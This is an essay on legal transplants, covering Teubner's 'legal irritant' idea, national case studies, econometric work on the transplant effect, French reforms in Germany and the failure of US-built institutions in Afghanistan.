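Teubner thinks the word "transplant" is misleading because it suggests that the host must either accept a foreign rule unchanged or reject it. He prefers "legal irritant". In his account, a foreign rule disturbs existing practice, and as lawyers rework the rule to deal with the disturbance, they also change the law around it.

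His example is good faith in British contract law. In 1994 Britain adopted regulations implementing a European directive on consumer contracts. Under these rules, a term is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense, contrary to good faith. British judges had long resisted general duties of good faith, and in 1992 the House of Lords called the doctrine "unworkable in practice".

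German judges, by contrast, had spent much of the century using the principle of good faith to adapt a rigid civil code to the country's upheavals. They relied on it to add duties missing from a contract, stop people from abusing their rights, and rewrite contracts when circumstances had changed drastically. German professors then organised these decisions into an elaborate system.

Britain had no comparable partnership between judges and professors. Teubner predicted that British judges would work out what good faith required in one kind of relationship at a time, such as landlord and tenant or doctor and patient. He also thought they might gradually become more willing to reason from broad principles. The directive was meant to make European contract law more uniform, but on this view it would produce a new difference between Britain and Germany.

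Teubner presented this partly as a guess, and it concerned a single principle. His theory is also difficult to refute, because almost any reaction to a foreign rule could count as irritation. But it explains why some laws are harder to move than others. Much of the law is only loosely connected to the rest of society, and lawyers can change it among themselves. Other laws are closely tied to how people outside the law work, such as how firms raise money or how hospitals treat patients. Those people respond more to prices or medical evidence than to a new statute, so the law will achieve little unless their circumstances change at the same time.

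### Japan, Colombia, Turkey and China

Japan prepared for its codes with unusual care. The government began to reorganise the courts in the 1870s, and judges introduced pieces of Western law case by case before the country had comprehensive codes. The drafters of the civil code worked mainly from French law at first and later from German law. They also had a precedent for borrowing, since the imperial court had adopted Chinese codes in the eighth century. The civil code of 1898 left considerable room for local custom. John Henry Wigmore, a Western jurist who observed the reforms, judged the codes to be "not in conflict with existing custom".

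The new courts and the law of contract and property thus took more than twenty years to establish. Family law took much longer. Its drafters had been especially careful not to ignore tradition, yet according to scholars whom Kahn-Freund cites, before the First World War it largely failed to influence what people did. Wigmore's comparison of the codes with custom does not show whether people followed them. On divorce, at least, law and practice seem to have matched only after the Second World War, under new legislation and in a very different Japan.

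Berkowitz and colleagues, who went on to test the idea statistically, treat Japan as a model of how to adapt foreign law. The explanation is plausible, but Japan also had a capable government determined to modernise the country, and a single case is not enough to separate the two causes.

Colombia prepared much less. Berkowitz and colleagues draw on a 1980 study by Robert Means, who found that Colombia adopted the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. Its lawmakers removed a requirement for the state to approve new corporations, apparently without considering the effect on business. Most of Europe still had the requirement, so Colombia's rule was unusually liberal. At the end of the century, Colombia revised the code using Chilean law as the model and made state approval compulsory, when most other countries had already relaxed that requirement. The legislative records contain no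 explanation for either change.

Colombia could import the text quickly because it shared a language with Spain and had inherited Spanish law. But it had few lawyers who could judge what they were importing, and that had evidently changed little about half a century later. The story is better evidence about the people who chose the law than about the merchants who were supposed to use it, because a badly chosen rule may do little harm if everyone ignores it.

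Turkey attempted a far more radical change in 1926, when the new republic under Kemal Atatürk abandoned Islamic law and adopted a civil code taken from Switzerland. Official law changed almost at once, but Kahn-Freund cites field research, including Paul Stirling's *Turkish Village* (1965), which showed that people in rural areas had rejected the Western family law. Four decades after the reform, they still largely married according to their own customs. Graziadei, writing eighty years after the reform, still describes official and unofficial law existing side by side.

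The Swiss code did have an effect in Turkey, though. The studies that found rejection were about the countryside, and Turkish legislators later revised the code to promote equality between men and women. The British in India had been more cautious, introducing English rules on contracts, crime and evidence but generally leaving marriage and inheritance to Hindu and Muslim law. Egypt's civil code of 1949 combined Western and Islamic law, and Iraq soon adopted a similar code.

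In the early twentieth century, China imported the limited liability company, whose owners risk only the money they put in. This protection makes it easier to raise money from strangers. Many firms began to call themselves limited liability companies, but Berkowitz and colleagues report William Kirby's finding that many of them were still unincorporated family businesses. Even firms that did incorporate raised little money from outsiders, because relatives supplied most of what they needed and made sure people kept their promises.

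A Chinese family could rename its firm in a day, but to bring in outside shareholders it would have had to persuade strangers to trust its accounts and the courts. It had little reason to try while relatives were willing to put up the money. Chinese owners may have understood the foreign form of company well but had no use for most of its features.

Watson could point out that all four countries managed to copy foreign law, and that lawmakers in Turkey and Colombia did so with little regard for how people lived. The results depended heavily on whether the law required people to give up arrangements they already relied on, such as customary marriage or loans from relatives. Kahn-Freund's emphasis on political power explains less here, since nobody had to stop Chinese families from selling shares to strangers. Legrand's phrase about meaningless words fits the Chinese company label well, but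 not Japanese contract law. However, scholars chose these cases to illustrate their arguments, so we cannot use them to judge how often each outcome occurs.

### Governments borrow repressive laws too

Most writing about legal transplants assumes that governments are looking for better law. The comparative lawyer Mathias Siems uses the term "malicious legal transplants" for cases in which a country adopts a harmful law and at least one of those involved intends the harm. In his main examples, one group uses foreign law to impose its norms on people who are doing the group no harm.

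Many historians think Mussolini more or less copied Fascist Italy's racial laws of 1938 from Nazi Germany to show solidarity with an ally. Others put more weight on Italy's own record, including its earlier rules on relations between Italians and the people of its colonies. Both could have influenced the laws, since a government may find a foreign model useful because it already has similar intentions.

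The history of section 377 of the Indian Penal Code is easier to trace. The British enacted the code in 1860, and section 377 made a crime of homosexual acts, which had previously met with social disapproval or perhaps a small fine. Other British colonies adopted the same provision, and many kept it after independence. India's Supreme Court did not end its use against consenting adults until 2018. The police could seldom prove that anyone had broken the law, but officials could still use it to discriminate against gay people. By Watson's standard, and judged by how long it lasted, this was one of the most successful transplants on record.

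Siems suggests several reasons why such laws spread. Simple and radical ideas are easier to pass on than complicated ones, and once a government has turned a moral or religious norm into a legal text, others can copy it word for word. A government may also want to please a powerful ally or donor, or a majority may want a law it can use against a minority.

Repressive laws may also depend on fewer people than commercial laws do. A commercial code achieves little unless merchants choose to use it and trust the courts to apply it. A government can persecute a minority without the minority's trust, but it needs police and officials who will carry out the law and enough other people who will not interfere.

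## Do borrowed legal systems work worse than home-grown ones?

In the 1990s economists began to study borrowed law statistically, by scoring the laws and courts of dozens of countries. At first they asked whose law a country should borrow, and only later whether how it borrowed mattered.

### Is some countries' law better to borrow?

Legal scholars group most legal systems into a few families. Judges built much of English common law case by case, while the French, German and Scandinavian families rely more on codes and statutes. In 1997 and 1998 the economist Rafael La Porta and three colleagues compared 49 non-socialist countries and found that common-law countries gave investors the strongest rights on paper. On their index of shareholder rights, the English family averaged 4.0, the Scandinavian family 3.0, and the French and German families 2.3. The German and Scandinavian countries had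 the best enforcement, but they were also among the richest in the sample. Once the team adjusted for income, countries with French law enforced their laws less well than common-law countries.

Some economists concluded that a poor country could speed up its development by adopting common law. According to Bakardjieva Engelbrekt's *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*, the findings also influenced the World Bank's Doing Business indicators, which in turn influenced many governments. She suspects that the economists' interest in law grew out of disappointment with reforms in Russia. One of La Porta's co-authors, Andrei Shleifer, had led a Harvard team that advised Russian reformers on privatisation in the early 1990s. Poland and the Czech Republic followed similar policies with far better results, and the economists wanted to know why.

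Bakardjieva Engelbrekt doubts that legal families can explain so much. Ecuador began with French law and later took ideas from common law, and Japan added American company law to its German codes, but La Porta's team classified such countries by the law they first adopted. The team also called French law rigid, although French judges had greatly expanded the civil code's few rules on damage. More basically, the theory treats French law in France and French law in a former colony as the same thing. La Porta's team conceded that France and Belgium, which both have French-law systems, are very rich.

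### The transplant effect

Berkowitz and colleagues reanalysed the same 49 countries to find out whether the way a country received its law mattered more than where the law came from. They argue that people take disputes to court if the law makes sense to them and suits their needs. People who use the courts have a reason to want better judges, and judges who understand the law can improve it in response. If the law makes little sense locally, people avoid the courts, the government has little reason to spend money on them, and judges get little practice, so the effects of a bad start can last for generations.

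The researchers classified 49 countries by how each first acquired a comprehensive legal system, usually in the nineteenth century. Ten developed theirs largely at home: Britain, France, Germany, Austria, Switzerland, the United States, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The other 39 received theirs from abroad. The researchers counted eleven of these as receptive transplants, because they adapted the foreign law to local conditions or their people already knew its basic principles. Japan, Israel, Argentina and Chile adapted it. Australia, Canada and New Zealand qualify because settlers brought their own law with them, although it was hardly familiar to the indigenous peoples. The remaining 28 met neither condition and count as unreceptive. They include India, Nigeria, Turkey, Spain and most of the Latin American countries in the sample.

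On paper the borrowed laws were just as good. Home-grown and transplanted systems both averaged exactly 3.0 on shareholder rights. To compare how well legal institutions worked in practice, Berkowitz and colleagues combined five scores from the years 1980 to 1995, each on a scale from zero to ten, into an index of legality:

Legality = 0.381J + 0.578R + 0.503C + 0.347E + 0.384K

J is the efficiency of the judiciary, R the rule of law and C the absence of corruption. E is high where the government is unlikely to seize property, and K is high where contracts are unlikely to be repudiated. Countries that do well on one score tend to do well on the others. The weights come from a standard statistical method and capture as much as possible of the differences between countries. The index ranged from 8.5 to 21.9, with an average of 16.

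Unreceptive transplants scored 3.017 points lower than other countries, after allowing for legal family and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That is 70 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. French law was associated with a score 2.060 points lower (48 percent), and OECD membership with one 4.271 points higher. These estimates give the following predictions, though a country's actual score may differ.

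| Country | How it got its law | Legal family | OECD member at the start of 1994 | Predicted legality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Home-grown | English | Yes | 21.0 |
| Japan | Receptive transplant | German | Yes | 21.0 |
| Belgium | Receptive transplant | French | Yes | 18.9 |
| Chile | Receptive transplant | French | No | 14.7 |
| Kenya | Unreceptive transplant | English | No | 13.7 |
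| Colombia | Unreceptive transplant | French | No | 11.7 |

The prediction is the same for Britain and Japan because the researchers detected no difference between home-grown legal systems and receptive transplants. The two groups together contain only 21 countries, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

They also estimated how much income weak legality might cost a country. Each additional point of legality was associated with an increase of 0.329 in the natural logarithm of income per head. Unreceptive transplants scored 3.017 points lower than other countries, a gap that corresponds to a drop of about 1.00 in the logarithm and would leave them with about 37 percent of the income they would otherwise have had. Colombia's income per head was $1,400 in 1994, and the researchers calculated that a receptive transplant would have raised it to about $3,785, close to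 Mexico's. The choice of legal family mattered less, and its estimated effect on income changed when they used a different measure of legality.

The estimated loss of income came entirely through lower legality, so Berkowitz and colleagues warned governments not to expect quick growth from legal reform. They cautiously advised borrowing from a country with a similar legal heritage, or spending heavily on information and training before adopting the law.

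### How much does the comparison prove?

The Colombian figure is hard to take literally. Good courts may make a country richer, but a rich country can also afford better courts. The correlation between legality and income per head was 0.91, so almost anything that made countries rich could look like a cause of good legal institutions. The researchers did not adjust for education, geography or how rich each country was before it received foreign law.

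Colonial rule makes it hard to isolate the effect of borrowing law. Many of the unreceptive transplants had been colonies in which a small European minority governed the local population. Colonial governments that imposed unfamiliar law often also took land and kept local people out of office, which could have damaged trust in the courts whatever the law contained.

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson (2001) explained a similar pattern differently. They argued that colonisers set up institutions to extract wealth where disease killed many European settlers, and institutions that protected property where settlers survived. Early death rates therefore helped to predict which former colonies were rich centuries later. David Albouy (2012) objected that the study used death rates from elsewhere for 36 of its 64 countries, and mixed rates for soldiers on campaign with rates for soldiers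 in barracks. The relationship became much weaker when he corrected for these problems. The three economists replied that it survived reasonable corrections. Whoever is right, the healthy colonies where Europeans settled, such as Australia, are also the ones that Berkowitz and colleagues count as familiar with the imported law, so the two explanations are very hard to separate.

The role of OECD membership is also unclear. Only 4 of the 28 unreceptive transplants were members at the start of 1994, compared with 18 of the other 21 countries. The researchers suggest that unreceptive borrowing may have made it harder for countries to join, in which case the 3.017 points would understate the damage. But membership could also just be a sign of wealth. They reply that membership would then predict income even among countries with equal legality, which it did not in their main analysis, but it did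 predict income when they repeated the analysis with data for 1997–98.

Some of the classifications are debatable too. Thailand counts as unreceptive, although it was never a colony and took from 1908 to 1935 to produce its codes with French and Belgian advisers. Uruguay also counts as unreceptive, although it borrowed mainly from neighbouring Argentina. Researchers who know which countries have good courts today may also unintentionally find more signs of careful adaptation in those countries' histories. Berkowitz and colleagues did test a few alternative classifications, and the estimated effect grew to 3.465 points when they treated Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive. Singapore and Hong Kong count as unreceptive but have courts with excellent reputations, so an unreceptive start evidently doesn't rule out good courts.

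Bakardjieva Engelbrekt finds the transplant effect more convincing than the theory of legal families. But she criticises La Porta's team for relying on ratings that came largely from think tanks and interest groups, whose biases are hard to see. Berkowitz and colleagues used the same ratings, though their analysis for 1997–98 is somewhat reassuring because it used a different set. In that analysis, unreceptive transplants scored 87 percent of a standard deviation lower, while the estimated effect of French law shrank to 35 percent. The pattern seems real, though nobody can be sure how much of it the borrowing caused.

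Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for Business Research avoided part of this problem by tracking changes in shareholder protection law in 25 countries from 1995 to 2005, when many governments were adopting rules that originated in Britain and the United States. In developing countries, these reforms raised stock market value relative to the size of the economy, whether the country had common law or civil law. Among rich countries, only those with common law benefited. The researchers also found evidence that investors' demands were prompting developing countries to change their laws. This fits the idea that borrowed law works where people want to use it, although stock market values are a poor guide to how ordinary courts treat tenants or small traders.

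### What did French rule do to Germany?

France occupied parts of Germany between 1792 and 1815, so researchers can compare occupied and unoccupied areas that had more in common than Kenya and Japan. The French introduced their civil code, abolished serfdom and the guilds, and began to turn feudal landholdings into ordinary property. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) argues that France chose its conquests for military and ideological reasons, not because it expected their economies to grow. If imposed law generally works badly, these territories should have fallen behind the rest of Germany.

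They found no sign that this happened. Their study covers 19 territories, eight of which France had ruled for between 3 and 19 years, and measures prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. West of the Elbe, where the territories were most alike, this share rose from 11.8 percent in 1800 to 43.6 percent in 1900 in the occupied territories, and from 8.5 to 35.6 percent in the others. Their main estimate implies that 19 years of French rule, as in the Rhineland, added 12 percentage points to the share by 1900. The gains appeared only after 1850, as industry spread and the freedom to enter a trade became more valuable.

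The evidence of a benefit is much weaker than the evidence against serious harm. The gains after 1800 were borderline statistically significant when territories were weighted by size, and far from significant when they were weighted equally. The occupied territories' proportional lead over the others also shrank, from 39 percent more urban in 1800 to 22 percent more urban in 1900.

Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2009) wrote in a working paper with the same title that the evidence did not support the view that institutions cannot be "transplanted". In the published article, they claim only that imposed reforms do not always fail. They suggest that these reforms may have lasted because the French changed so much at once and weakened the old elites. In the Rhineland, which passed to Prussia in 1815, a new elite that had gained from the reforms fought successfully to keep the French codes.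 In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old rulers returned and reversed most of the changes. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that they cannot show that their explanation is correct, but it fits the idea that rules last when powerful people have a reason to defend them.

Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, reject Acemoglu and colleagues' whole account. They argue that the study misdated several reforms, and that with the right dates the occupied territories differed little from the rest. French rule often lasted only three to six years, which they consider too short to have shaped an economy several decades later. They think coal and the industry that existed before 1789 explain which regions industrialised first. Acemoglu and colleagues had earlier left out the coal-rich Ruhr as a check, and got a similar estimate that was no longer statistically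 significant.

*Can Institutional Transplants Work?* (Edwards 2021) uses much more detailed data, on 447 Prussian counties. The economists Lecce and Ogliari had argued from the same data that French reforms helped counties culturally close to France, mostly Catholic ones, and harmed Protestant ones. Edwards objects that they overlooked a much older difference between west and east. Around 1800, manufacturing employed 9.7 percent of the population in western Prussia and 3.6 percent in the east, where landlords were far more powerful. Most of the counties that France ruled were in the west. Before he allowed for this, French rule appeared to raise schoolteachers' incomes by about 13 percent in a wholly Catholic county. Once he accounted for how far east each county lay, the gain became a loss of 4 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. He found no clear benefit on any of his five measures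 of prosperity.

Acemoglu and colleagues had also allowed for how far east each territory lay, and their estimate grew. The two studies disagree partly because they measure prosperity differently. Edwards thinks town populations are a poor guide to prosperity, since much of Germany's early industry was in the countryside. His county data are also better suited to separating French influence from older regional differences than a comparison of 13 territories west of the Elbe.

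In *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation* (2023), Donges, Meier and Silva counted patents instead. They report more than twice as many per head in the counties that France occupied longest as in those it never occupied, and attribute this more to equality before the law and the freedom to enter a trade than to the other reforms. But the longest occupations were in the Rhineland and the Palatinate, and the Rhineland was already unusually advanced when the French arrived. It also kept the civil code throughout the nineteenth century, and even Edwards allows that the code may have done some good there.

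Imposed law therefore does not seem to have held western Germany back, but whether it helped is uncertain. Even a clear success there would be limited evidence about more distant transplants, because the Rhineland already had busy commerce and weak landlords, so a code that suited merchants and property owners had people ready to use it.

### Can institutions outlive the state that made them?

The economists Melissa Dell, Nathan Lane and Pablo Querubin (2018) compared Vietnamese villages on either side of an old boundary between Dai Viet and the Khmer Empire. Dai Viet, which had modelled its bureaucracy on China's, governed through organised villages, while the Khmer Empire relied on personal ties between patrons and clients. The villages on the Dai Viet side are still better off, and their people are better at organising to provide local services, even though both sides have long had the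 same government. The researchers think villagers learned to cooperate under Dai Viet and that the habit outlasted the state. If they are right, even a state built on a foreign model can instil lasting habits.

Sascha Becker and colleagues (2016) made a similar comparison in Eastern Europe, where the former Habsburg border runs through several present-day countries. The empire collapsed in 1918, and people on both sides of the line have shared the same national laws and governments for generations. Yet those on the formerly Habsburg side trust the courts and police more and encounter less bribery in them. The shared laws can't easily explain this difference. More likely, parents passed on their expectations of officials, and officials went on meeting them.

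Such expectations probably took a long time to form. Most of the formerly Habsburg areas in the study had been part of the empire for well over a century, whereas Napoleon's Kingdom of Westphalia lasted six years.

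## What did the United States build in Afghanistan, and why did it collapse?

The United States and its allies had almost twenty years to build a state in Afghanistan. By 2021 it had a constitution, an elected parliament, a supreme court and, on paper, about 300,000 soldiers and police. On 6 August that year the Taliban took their first provincial capital, Zaranj, and a member of parliament from the province said that nobody had fought them for it. Nine days later President Ashraf Ghani fled the country by helicopter and the government collapsed.

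The Taliban are an Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan in the late 1990s. They sheltered al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and an American-led campaign drove them from power by the end of that year. At first the United States wanted only to destroy al-Qaeda and stop it from returning. By the end of 2002 Congress was also calling for a new democratic government that would represent all the country's ethnic groups.

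In 2008 Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) to monitor reconstruction spending. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) states that Congress had appropriated $144.7 billion for reconstruction by August 2021. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is far more than the United States spent on the Marshall Plan for Europe after the Second World War. Nearly $90 billion of it was for the Afghan security forces. Fighting the war cost another $763 billion, and tens of thousands of people died, including more than 2,450 American service members.

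American officials called the work reconstruction, but Afghanistan had never had many of the institutions they were trying to create. In 2001 nearly two-thirds of adults could not read, and one child in four died before age five. The World Bank described the country's formal state institutions as severely undermined or nonexistent.

According to SIGAR, the United States intended its spending to help the Afghan government restore security, enforce the law, revive the economy and provide roads, electricity, schools and clinics. In theory, Afghans would then see their government as capable and legitimate and stop supporting the Taliban, leaving al-Qaeda with nowhere to return to.

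This theory was partly circular. People were supposed to trust the government once it protected them, but the police could not protect people who did not trust them enough to report where the bombs were. The theory also assumed that Afghan leaders wanted honest courts and fair elections, and that Afghans would credit their own government with services that foreigners paid for.

### Where did Afghans take their disputes?

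A farmer whose neighbour had seized his field could go to a state court, the village elders or, in much of the country, a Taliban judge. Most people avoided the state courts. Swenson (2017), in *Why U.S. Efforts to Promote the Rule of Law in Afghanistan Failed*, cites an estimate that other bodies handled 80 to 90 percent of disputes, though he warns that hard data are rare.

The usual alternative was a council of elders, which Pashtuns, the largest ethnic group, call a jirga and other Afghans generally call a shura. The criminologist Ali Wardak (2016) explains in *A Decade and a Half of Rebuilding Afghanistan's Justice System* that people preferred these councils because they were nearby, quick and cheap, followed local custom, and tried to reconcile the two families. In a 2015 survey by the Asia Foundation, 80.0 percent of people who had taken a dispute to a council called the councils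 fair and trusted, compared with 59.9 percent of those who had used a state court. The second figure may be too high, because people who expected to pay a bribe had good reason to avoid the courts.

The councils had serious faults. Most of them excluded women, local strongmen influenced some of them, and tribal law allowed a forced marriage as compensation for a wrong. They also had trouble making a decision final. Adam Baczko observed, according to CPI Geneva's review of his book, that there were so many councils that a person who disliked one jirga's decision could go to another.

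American aid went mainly to the state courts. Swenson counts more than $1 billion spent on over sixty justice programmes. The largest, the State Department's Justice Sector Support Program, cost $241 million between 2005 and 2014. It ran more than 300 courses for 13,500 students and set up a computer system that held data on 104,000 cases. Auditors found no evidence that it had advanced the rule of law.

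These programmes treated the courts' problem as a lack of knowledge and equipment. The courts did lack both, but Swenson thinks the main trouble was that the government of Hamid Karzai, president until 2014, did not want to be bound by law. The constitution declared the judges independent, but in practice they answered to the president. When contractors proposed reforms, the Supreme Court often made its approval conditional on events that never happened. USAID, the American aid agency, nearly doubled one programme's funding although it knew the Supreme Court had no interest in continuing the work.

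Several programmes also paid for publicity to tell Afghans about their rights and encourage them to use the courts. Swenson objects that Afghans already knew what the courts were like, and that sending more people to corrupt judges gave those judges more people to extort. The courts could be dangerous for the people donors most wanted to help. A woman who fled a violent home and asked the state for protection could be charged with having sex outside marriage. According to SIGAR, Human Rights Watch estimated in 2013 that half of the women in Afghan prisons were held on charges of "moral crimes".

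From 2010 the United States also paid to strengthen village councils, mainly in districts its troops had just cleared of Taliban. One programme, which cost nearly $40 million, was supposed to connect the councils to the state courts. Courts and officials referred more cases to the councils, but the councils did not send more cases to the courts. Swenson adds that the programme worked with the elders most willing to cooperate, who were often not the most respected, and that whatever authority they gained from American backing disappeared when that backing ended.

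### Why did people use Taliban courts?

Taliban judges were competing with the state by 2003, and within a few years their courts were central to the insurgency. *Courting Civilians During Conflict* (Grasse, Sexton and Wright, 2024) describes judges who travelled within a district and heard the major disputes that state courts and elders had failed to settle. Elders can mediate when both sides prefer an agreement to a feud. But if one family would gain by taking disputed land anyway, somebody has to force it to comply, and the Taliban had armed men who could. In one village in Ghaziabad district, a quarrel between two families over a forest had made life unsafe for everyone. Taliban judges settled it and backed their ruling with a threat of arson.

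A lawyer who studied the Taliban's courts told The National (*Afghans flock to Taliban courts seeking swift justice*) that they were organised and kept documents, whereas tribal justice was mostly verbal. The courts' rulings also gave people who won cases a stake in the insurgency, because the losers might get those cases reopened if the government returned. *Rebel rule of law* (Jackson and Weigand, 2020), which draws on dozens of interviews, found that the Taliban used their courts to push aside the customary councils as well as the state.

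Grasse and colleagues compared districts that received one of these courts in the early 2010s with districts that never did, giving most weight to comparison districts that had similar trends beforehand. Where the courts arrived, willingness to use state courts fell by 15 percent and support for the Taliban's return to power rose by 23 percent. There were fewer major disputes between civilians, but the Taliban intimidated more civilians and attacked coalition troops more often.

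The Taliban chose where to send their judges, so they may have picked districts where support for them was already growing. The researchers got similar results when they accounted for how much of each district the Taliban had previously controlled, which makes that explanation less likely. They also doubt that fear of answering honestly explains the whole change in opinion. But Afghans were not choosing freely between courts, because the Taliban sent letters at night threatening to kill people, and their families, if they cooperated with the government or foreign programmes.

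American planners believed that the Taliban were filling a "justice vacuum". Wardak partly agrees, at least about many rural areas, while Swenson says there never was one, because elders had been settling disputes all along. The two views can be reconciled if, as the evidence on enforcement suggests, villages had plenty of people who could hear a case but few who could make a powerful loser obey.

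SIGAR blames the failure of the state courts partly on their foreign design, and says they ran counter to the Afghan custom of settling disputes within the community. This cannot be the whole explanation, because many Afghans accepted the Taliban's courts, which also departed from that custom. The Taliban's courts had appointed judges and written records, and they imposed rulings from outside the village. But their judges applied a religious law that people recognised, decided cases quickly and had a reputation for refusing bribes.

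### Elections that Washington had to settle

An election can settle who governs only if the losers accept the result. The 2004 constitution made this difficult. It gave the president sole power to appoint provincial governors, so a candidate who lost the presidency lost most of the power at stake. The rules for electing parliament also discouraged political parties, through which losing candidates might have kept some influence. American officials supported the strong presidency and went along with the voting rules.

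Swenson writes that there was fraud "on an industrial scale" in every election after 2004. In 2014 Ghani and Abdullah Abdullah both claimed the presidency. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, persuaded them to share power, with Ghani as president and Abdullah in a new post of chief executive that the constitution did not provide for. The deal avoided a possible civil war, but Afghan politicians learned from it that a loser could bargain for office by refusing to concede.

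Only about 10 percent of eligible voters took part in the 2019 presidential election. Allegations of fraud delayed the result for five months. Officials then declared Ghani the winner, but Abdullah refused to accept the result. On 9 March 2020 both men held inauguration ceremonies in Kabul. The American envoy and the commander of American forces attended Ghani's. Michael McKinley, a former ambassador, told SIGAR that the election should have been "the biggest red flag on earth" that the political system had no legitimacy.

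The low turnout is weaker evidence than McKinley suggests, because voting was dangerous and some supporters of the republic must have stayed home. The two inaugurations are stronger evidence, because they show that after four presidential elections the country's leading politicians still did not treat the official count as binding.

### An army that depended on American support

Security took the largest share of the money. The United States designed the Afghan forces as a "mirror image" of its own, as SIGAR put it in its 2023 report on their collapse. American ground troops fight with the help of aircraft, skilled maintenance crews and experienced commanders. Air University's *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force* explains that Afghan soldiers also learned to rely on overwhelming air power, but never got an air force that could maintain itself. The Afghan forces therefore depended on foreign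 contractors and American pilots. In 2019 the United States carried out 7,423 airstrikes, the most in at least a decade, and senior Afghan officials said their forces were regaining territory.

Nobody knew how large the Afghan army and police were. Corrupt officers invented "ghost" soldiers and police to pocket their pay, and the official count was plainly wrong. The payroll system listed 111,850 police on 24 June 2021 and 112,924 on 14 August, the day before the government fell. It recorded 93.5 percent of the August total as present for duty, although the Taliban already held most of the country. Khalid Payenda, who had been acting finance minister, later guessed that the army and police together had at most 40,000 to 50,000 real members.

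Even a much smaller force might have held out longer if its members had expected each other to fight. By July 2021 the Taliban controlled about half of the country's districts, many of which had surrendered without a fight. Like the people under weak courts in the earlier example, a policeman who hears that the next district has surrendered and that no aircraft are coming has little to gain by staying at his post. The Taliban had far less equipment, but they did not need to defeat every garrison once the defenders stopped counting on one another.

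### A state that lived on grants

In 2020 foreign donors gave the Afghan government about $8.6 billion in grants, which covered nearly 76 percent of public spending. The government raised about $2.28 billion itself. Income per head had risen from $117 in 2001 to $669 in 2012, but SIGAR attributes the growth to lavish foreign spending that could not last.

Money on this scale was easy to steal. In 2010 Kabul Bank, the country's largest private bank, nearly collapsed after lending to fictitious companies for the benefit of well-connected shareholders. Investigators put the theft at about $982 million. The bank also handled the pay of Afghan soldiers and police, and used that money to hide its losses from customers.

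Foreign donors supplied roughly 90 percent of the justice system's budget, but this did not give them control. Swenson explains that Karzai's circle understood Washington was unwilling to let the government fall to the Taliban, so a threat to withhold aid was hard to believe. The weaker the government became, the less believable the threat was. A government that did not need its citizens' taxes also had less reason to earn their consent.

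### Why did it collapse?

Poor design convincingly explains the army's weakness. It explains less about the courts, which failed mostly because powerful people preferred them weak. In July 2010, for example, Afghan police arrested an aide to Karzai after a wiretap recorded him asking for a bribe to obstruct a corruption inquiry. Karzai had him released within hours. The *New York Times* reported that the CIA was paying the aide. If so, one American agency was funding an official whom others were helping to prosecute.

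Some of the corruption followed from an early decision to rule through local strongmen. Many were warlords whose abuses had made the Taliban look attractive in the 1990s. The historian Carter Malkasian, a former adviser to the American military, notes that the United States had only about 8,000 troops in the country in 2002, so it needed armed Afghan allies. Some of these allies used the Americans to settle private scores. Nick Carter, a British general, told SIGAR that the governor of Kandahar had got coalition forces to attack his rivals by calling them Taliban, and that this drove people into the insurgency.

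The alliances did sometimes bring order. Abdul Raziq, the police commander in Kandahar, faced accusations of torture and mass killing, but an American general who had overseen the training of Afghan forces said there was "absolute security" wherever Raziq was in charge. That security depended on fear of Raziq himself, and the Taliban assassinated him in 2018.

Other critics trace the collapse to the Bonn conference of December 2001, where Afghan factions agreed on an interim government. Nobody invited the Taliban, who had just lost the war but still had support in parts of the country. *Snatching Defeat from the Jaws of Victory* (2023), a working paper from Tufts University, argues that American officials wrongly treated the Taliban and al-Qaeda as allies with the same aims, when the Taliban cared mainly about Afghanistan. Douglas Lute, who advised two presidents on the war, said that the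 exclusion "set the fuse" for the fall of Kabul. Ronald Neumann, a former ambassador, replies that the war looked won in 2002 and that hardly anyone could have foreseen the need to include a defeated enemy. Neumann has a fair point about blame, but excluding the Taliban could have been a serious mistake even if it was understandable.

In February 2020 the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha on the withdrawal of American forces. The Afghan government had no part in the talks. The Americans then limited their airstrikes, and in April 2021 President Biden announced that the last troops would leave. *SIGAR Releases Interim Report on Collapse of Afghan Security Forces* (Klehm, 2022) summarises an interim report from the inspector general, which called the decision to withdraw troops and contractors the largest factor in the collapse of the Afghan forces. Afghan leaders made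 matters worse by hardly preparing for the withdrawal, because they did not believe the Americans would really go.

The withdrawal explains why the government fell in August 2021, and probably why it fell so fast, but not why a force that had cost nearly $90 billion could not survive without American help. The Taliban were also gaining ground well before the last troops left, and late in the war they held more territory than at any time since 2001. *Why Did the Taliban Win (Again) in Afghanistan?* (Weigand, 2022) traces their victory to the failure to build an authority that Afghans regarded as legitimate. Surveys from late 2020 fit this view. *Providing Rural Justice Aided Taliban's Takeover of Afghanistan* (The Diplomat, 2024) reports that more than 60 percent of Afghans supported peace and were indifferent to whether the Taliban would be in control. Because of this indifference, few people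 were willing to die defending the republic.

### Could it have gone differently?

Many of the former senior officials and other participants SIGAR interviewed thought that success had been unlikely for years, though they disagreed about when failure became unavoidable. William Wood, ambassador from 2007 to 2009, said he had sensed even in his early days there that "we were kidding ourselves". Malkasian thought that by 2012 very few people still expected to defeat the insurgency and leave the government in full control. James Dobbins, a former special envoy, said that winning was probably no longer possible "by 2014 or 2020". Several others blamed the Doha agreement. All of them were speaking after the collapse, when it is easy to remember having had doubts, and American officials had remained optimistic in public until the last week.

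Some of those interviewed thought the United States should have stayed. Hugo Llorens, who ran the embassy in Kabul for a time, believed that a lasting presence was affordable and could have pushed the Taliban into a settlement. The Dispatch calls it a myth that the mission was impossible, and points out that only 2,500 American troops remained before the final withdrawal. A small force might well have kept the government in Kabul for longer, though that would have been a smaller achievement than building one that could stand by itself. The number was also low partly because of the truce with the Taliban, who would have had every reason to resume attacks on the Americans if they had stayed, and Malkasian saw very little evidence that Afghan forces would then have succeeded.

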